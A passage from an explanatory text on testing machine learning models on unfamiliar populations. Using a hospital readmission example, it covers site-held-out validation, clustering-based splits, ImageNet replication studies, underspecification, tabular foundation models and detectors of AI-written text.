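2. Build the model on the other 8,000 records, including the choice of variables, settings and alert threshold.
3. Test it on the site they left out.
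4. Repeat for the other four sites.

Say recall is 71, 68, 66, 63 and 52% at the five sites. Together the models catch 320 of the 500 readmissions, or 64%. Treating the 500 as independent gives a 95% interval from 60 to 68%, which is far too narrow for a claim about a new site, because the analysts have only seen five. The standard deviation between the sites is 7.3 points. If sites vary roughly along a bell curve, the 95% interval for recall on 100 readmissions at a sixth site is

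$$64 \pm 2.78 \times 7.3 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 64 \pm 22$$

or 42 to 86%. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five sites give only a rough idea of the spread, and the 1/5 allows for the uncertainty in their average. Even with unlimited records from each site, the margin would still be about 17 points. The calculation also assumes that the sixth site differs from the first five no more than they differ from each other. That may be fair for a new site of the same hospital, but probably not for a hospital across the country.

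The sources can be groups of people or time periods as well as places. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful shifts, splits its datasets by hospital, US state, education level and date, with one split at the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008.

Sources that closely resemble each other should be left out of training together. *MD-ProTector* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, uses texts from 27 language models in seven families, such as LLaMA and OPT. It leaves one whole family at a time out of both training and validation. Otherwise a detector could be trained on one version of LLaMA and tested on another.

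### Fresh samples and held-out clusters

If all records come from one source, analysts can collect a new sample elsewhere. They should fix the model and its alert threshold first, then include every eligible patient over a set period and record the outcome by the original rules. The Epic sepsis model's scores depended heavily on the definition of sepsis, so a new definition would make the two tests hard to compare.

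If the analysts can't collect new records, they can make an unfamiliar test set from the pool. The usual tool is *k*-means clustering, which assigns each record to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The analysts then leave out one cluster at a time, as they did with the sites. Ploton and colleagues did this with geographical clusters of forest.

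The records may cluster by outcome, which could put most readmissions in one cluster. Napoli and White (2025), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, describe an earlier method by Wecker and colleagues that prevents this by controlling each cluster's size and its share of each class.

A score on a held-out cluster shows how much worse the model gets when patients are less like those it was trained on. It doesn't estimate the error in any real population, since no hospital admits only the patients in one cluster.

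### Validation records that differ as much as possible

Napoli and White use clusters for validation instead of testing. They want to find which of many candidate settings will work best on a new population. Matched validation records may favour settings that rely on quirks of the training population, so they choose the validation set with the largest MMD from the training set, while fixing its size and its share of each class. Tan and Grellois's swapping method instead made the MMD as small as it could.

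Searching through every possible split would be hopeless, but Napoli and White prove that the problem is the same as sorting the records into two clusters. If *n*<sub>T</sub> records are for training and *n*<sub>V</sub> for validation, out of *n*, then

$$\frac{n_T\, n_V}{n}\,\lVert \mu_T - \mu_V \rVert^2 = S - W$$

Here μ<sub>T</sub> and μ<sub>V</sub> are the averages of the two sets after the kernel has transformed the records, so the distance between them is the MMD. *S* is the sum of squared distances from all the records to their overall average, and *W* is the sum of squared distances from each record to the average of its own set. Because *S* is the same for every split and the set sizes are fixed, the split with the largest MMD has the smallest *W*, which *k*-means tries to minimise.

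The ten patients from the section on matching methods, aged 20 to 95, illustrate this. With the simplest kernel, the MMD is the difference in average age. For a validation set of two, the method would pick the patients aged 20 and 35, whose average age is 27.5, compared with 64.25 for the other eight. The best-matched pair, aged 50 and 65, had an average of 57.5, compared with 56.75 for the other eight.

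For real data, the method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on all the records available for training and validation, and describe each record by the network's internal features.
2. Start with any division into two sets and find the centre of each.
3. Reassign the records so that the total squared distance to the centres is as small as possible, with the required number from each class in each set. A standard technique, linear programming, finds the best assignment.
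4. Recalculate the centres and repeat step 3 until nothing changes.

Napoli and White tried this on six datasets with several sources each, including tissue images from five hospitals and recordings of humpback whales from four locations. They used DomainBed, a test framework from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which keeps one source aside for the final test. The table gives the average accuracy on that unseen source:

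| Choice of validation records | Settings chosen on the validation records (%) | Settings chosen on the unseen source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.7 | 80.1 |
| One further source left out | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| Clusters, linear kernel | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| Clusters, Gaussian kernel | 77.0 | 80.2 |

The last column shows the result that would have been possible with perfect information about the new population. Clustering closed about half the gap between random validation and that limit. The cluster splits left training sets that were about as good as random ones, so the gain came from choosing better settings. Leaving out a whole source for validation lowered the score by about three points because the models then learned from fewer sources. Refitting the chosen settings on all the sources would probably recover most of that loss. Clustering's lead over leaving out a source was within the margin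 of error.

The typical gain is probably smaller than in this table. Napoli and White deliberately chose datasets and training methods for which random validation left room for improvement, and nearly all their models used one small network design. They advise using a random validation set when no shift is expected.

### Unfamiliar patients or harder ones

A recall of 52% at the fifth site could mean that the model transfers badly or that readmissions there are hard for any model to predict. Results on clusters are ambiguous in the same way, and often more so, because a cluster of unusual patients may well be one whose outcomes are hard to predict.

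A matched test on the same patients can separate the two explanations. The analysts cross-validate on five random folds, so each model again trains on 8,000 records, but now about 1,600 of them come from each site. They then work out recall for each site:

| Site | Recall, site left out of training (%) | Recall, site included in training (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 78 | 7 |
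| 2 | 68 | 72 | 4 |
| 3 | 66 | 71 | 5 |
| 4 | 63 | 71 | 8 |
| 5 | 52 | 58 | 6 |
| All | 64 | 70 | 6 |

Recall at site 5 is 18 points below the overall 70%, but 12 of those points remain when the training data include the site's own patients. At site 1, leaving its patients out of training lowers recall by 7 points. Comparing the site with the overall figure hides this loss, because its patients are easier to predict and recall there is still 71%.

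The two columns cover the same readmissions, so the analysts can compare them in pairs. The 6-point loss at site 5 could easily be due to chance, like model B's 6-point lead in recall over model A. But suppose that over all five sites, the models trained with a site's own patients catch 50 readmissions that the others miss, and miss 20 that the others catch. Then *z* is 30/√70, or about 3.6, and chance is a poor explanation for the overall loss. (This is approximate, because the models share training records.)

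With a fresh sample from another hospital, the analysts can cross-validate a new model within the sample and compare the original model's performance against it. If the sample is small, the new model will be worse than one trained on more data from that hospital, and the comparison will understate how much the original model's performance suffered from the change of hospital.

### The second ImageNet test set

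Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected the best-known fresh samples in machine learning in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. For ImageNet, they went back to the photo site Flickr and took pictures uploaded in a similar period. Paid annotators then checked the labels using the original instructions. The researchers tested models from about a decade of research on the new images.

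Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

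The two models at the top swapped places, but they scored the same on the new images and nearly the same on the old ones. The stable order is good evidence that ResNet-152 is better than AlexNet, but much weaker evidence about which of two close competitors to choose.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate images, they got almost exactly the original accuracies. Researchers had reused both original test sets for years, but if overfitting to them had caused the drop, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the original test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Sampling error was about one point either way, too small to explain much of the drop.

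This was surprising because they had tried to match the difficulty. For each image they measured the selection frequency, the share of annotators who said it showed the labelled object, and then picked new images with the same distribution of frequencies as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this step. About ten annotators had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. Most candidate images from Flickr matched their labels less well than the ImageNet images, which had already been filtered. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to chance for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet one.

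In a simplified model with Engstrom and colleagues' illustrative parameters, a share *n*/(*n* + 4) of a set matched with *n* annotators per image follows the intended distribution, and the rest looks like unfiltered Flickr images. That remainder is 29% of the set with 10 annotators and 9% with 40.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new annotators judge each image. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. The earlier measurements had given 71% and 73%, so the two sets had seemed well matched. After correcting for the flaw, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

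Both groups agree that the new images are harder. Recht and colleagues interpreted the drop as evidence that models are brittle, whereas the later group estimated that most of it came from an accident in how the test set was built. The second explanation seems more convincing for the size of the drop. It doesn't affect the ranking, because every model was tested on the same images.

The flaw could also affect a hospital that matches its patients with those at another hospital on a single blood-pressure reading. If blood pressure is generally lower at the other hospital, a high reading there is more likely to have been unusually high for that patient that day. Comparing the same readings afterwards would show a perfect match, so the analysts would have to measure blood pressure again to find the problem.

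### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked whether a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar data in general. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large neural networks, and plotted one accuracy against the other. They used a probit scale, which stretches the values near 0 and 100%, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On that scale the models often fell close to a straight line:

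| Unfamiliar data | R² of the line |
|---|---|
| The new CIFAR-10 test set | 0.995 |
| The new ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of data usually moved it along the line instead of off it, so the ranking from a matched test would mostly hold on the new data too.

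These figures somewhat overstate how well the ranking holds. R² is higher when the values are more spread out, as with the lengths of stay in the section on comparing models. The original ImageNet accuracies ran from about 21 to 83%, and over a range that wide a line can fit almost perfectly even when models with similar accuracies swap ranks.

### When the line bends or reverses

Miller and colleagues found an exception in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread. The images come from hospitals that stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95%, so a matched test could not have shown which models would do well there.

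Sometimes the matched test favours a model that does worse on a different population. Suppose staff at the hospital enter a code for patients they expect to see again. In some difficult group of patients, a model that relies on the code is correct for 90%, while one that ignores it is correct for 80%. At another hospital, where staff use the code for something else, the first model drops to 60% and the second stays at 80%.

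Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in practice. They took ten copies of a network that differed in their pretraining seed and retrained the last layer of each on Camelyon17, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among models built on the same copy, higher accuracy at the hospitals used in training nearly always went with lower accuracy at the new hospital, although the differences at the training hospitals were small. The pattern was much clearer with a second training method, which pushes models to use different features.

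The reversal disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten copies together. They argue that earlier studies missed the reversal because they sampled too narrow a range of models. They also found the reversal to some extent in four of five other datasets.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that errors in the recorded outcomes, together with irrelevant features, can also be enough to make the relationship between accuracy on the original population and accuracy on the new one negative. Hospital records are at risk of this because they contain plenty of irrelevant features and may miss readmissions to other hospitals.

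### Models with equal scores

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models with the same matched score can behave very differently in use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training population. Which of these models the analysts get may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

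In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image network on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy on the ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

They found similar differences in medicine. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. The new test set was much smaller, with 287 images against 3,712, but its size didn't explain the greater variation (p = 0.007).

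In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues used hospital records to predict kidney injury with 15 networks that differed in seed and in one component. The networks scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the standard test, using a measure that combines recall and precision. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and spread further apart, so the networks had relied to different degrees on when staff order tests and which ones they order, habits that can easily differ between hospitals.

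In the Camelyon17 reversals, doing better at the new hospital meant giving up some accuracy at the familiar ones. If models differ only on unfamiliar data, the analysts can use a second test to pick the better one without losing accuracy on familiar patients. But they then have to use the exact model they tested, because refitting on the whole pool, which is usually sensible after a matched test, may produce a model with the same matched score but different behaviour elsewhere. If they refit, they should repeat the second test on records they kept out of the refit, or at least check how much the result varies between seeds.

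### Rankings on tabular data

Most of this evidence comes from images. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of interpretable models, points out that tables have received much less attention, although they are the most common kind of data in practice.

Recent work on tables has concentrated on tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that read the training records as input and predict new rows without further fitting. *Beyond IID* compared three of them with eight conventional methods on 142 datasets. The pretrained models did best on tasks suited to a random split, but well-tuned conventional methods did better on tasks that call for grouped splits, such as predicting for new hospitals or customers. Grouped splits were still associated with a worse rank for the pretrained models after the researchers controlled for the size and type of data. Several of the researchers develop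 such models, which makes the unfavourable result more believable.

Those results compare different datasets, so the tasks may also differ in other ways. For two datasets, the researchers ranked the methods with both kinds of split. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of methods in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other, so the random split reversed about a quarter of the pairs in the first and a fifth in the second. The researchers picked these two datasets as examples, so the typical effect may be smaller. Date-based splits also changed some rankings in Rubachev and colleagues' TabReD benchmark.

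Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, found more stable rankings. They tested nine pretrained models on predicting who votes, which children have high blood lead levels, and who repays a home loan. The voting split left the southern US states out of training, the lead split divided children by household poverty, and the loan split changed how common repayment was. Models with a higher AUC on records from the training distribution generally also had a higher AUC on records from outside it.

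The order did change on the loan task. The models' AUCs on the familiar test set lay between 0.70 and 0.74, and two models from the middle of that range did best on the unfamiliar records. But the familiar test set had only 278 records, which gives each AUC a standard error of at least 0.03. The differences between models are more precise than that because all the models were tested on the same records, though much of the original order could still be luck. If so, the matched test never established a ranking that could hold or fail on the new population.

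Loza and colleagues also write that every model did worse under distribution shift, but some of their results show slight improvements. They had no reference models trained on the left-out groups, so they can't separate how much of each drop came from the groups being unfamiliar to the model and how much came from the groups being harder to predict.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Programs that detect AI-written text face a new population whenever a company releases a new language model. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors on classifying texts as human, machine or mixed. One was simply RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, fine-tuned on the training texts.

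| Detector | Familiar texts (%) | New generator (%) | New subject area (%) | Both new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-DetectAIve | 94.3 | 75.7 | 52.8 | 62.9 |
| FAID | 95.6 | 93.3 | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| RoBERTa | 93.7 | 92.7 | 72.7 | 67.7 |

The three models score within two points of each other on familiar texts, with RoBERTa last, but RoBERTa leads by ten points on new subjects. Someone choosing by the scores on familiar texts would pick FAID, which is a reasonable choice for new generators but a poor one for new subjects.

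The choice of measure can also hide a failure. Schools want very few false accusations, so Shen and colleagues also measured recall with the false-alarm rate held at 1%. A RoBERTa detector trained on the MIRAGE benchmark had an AUC of 0.920 on another benchmark, but at that false-alarm rate it caught only 4.2% of the machine-written texts there.

*Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) tested detectors on three generators absent from training: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Results varied widely across the generators. On GPT-5, the paper's own detector and its strongest competitor both reached 68.85% accuracy. Adding GPT-5 texts to the training data only partly solved the problem, so it was partly that those texts were harder to recognise.

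Models sometimes perform well on a different population. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) reports that a detector trained on texts from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA reached 98.5% on a test with texts from Claude, which were not in its training data. One such result is weak evidence about how the detector will do on another generator, so it is better to leave out several generators in turn and test on each.

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) report that one of their detectors had an F1 of 0.97 on familiar texts but did much worse on other subjects and generators. The features that best separated human from machine writing within one dataset were also the most sensitive to changes of subject, formatting and text length. A detector that relies more on these features may do better in the matched test and worse outside it, like the model that relied on the hospital's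 special code.

### What to report

To judge claims about a new population, readers need to know how the researchers made both tests. General checklists such as REFORMS and, for clinical prediction models, TRIPOD+AI help with this. D'Amour and colleagues note that some reporting standards, including ones for medical AI, require a test on shifted data.

For the hospital with five sites, the part of the report about the split could look like this:

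| Item | What the hospital would write |
|---|---|
| Unit | One admission, with all of a patient's admissions in the same fold |
| Dates | Discharges from January 2023 to December 2025 |
| Share held out | 20% in each of five folds: 2,000 admissions, 100 readmissions |
| Variables matched | Readmission and type of admission |
| Matched score | Recall 70% (95% interval about 66 to 74%) |
| Score on unfamiliar sites | Recall 64%, from 52 to 71% by site (95% interval for a new site 42 to 86%) |
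| Population claimed | Patients at these five sites, under current discharge practice |

The first interval is approximate and would be wider if many patients had several admissions. The report should also give the false-alarm rate for both tests, since a model can increase recall by raising more alerts.

A report that ranks one model above another needs to include each model's score on both tests, the paired difference between the models on each test, and the number of seeds. It should also state whether anyone used the second test to choose the model, because that would probably make the 64% too high.

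The last row of the table is the easiest to leave out. "The model predicts readmission with 70% recall" doesn't specify a population, so a reader at another hospital may well assume that the claim applies there too. With data from only five sites, the analysts could say that the model would probably work at a sixth site of the same hospital, with recall that might be anywhere from 42 to 86%, but they have no data to support a claim about hospitals in general.
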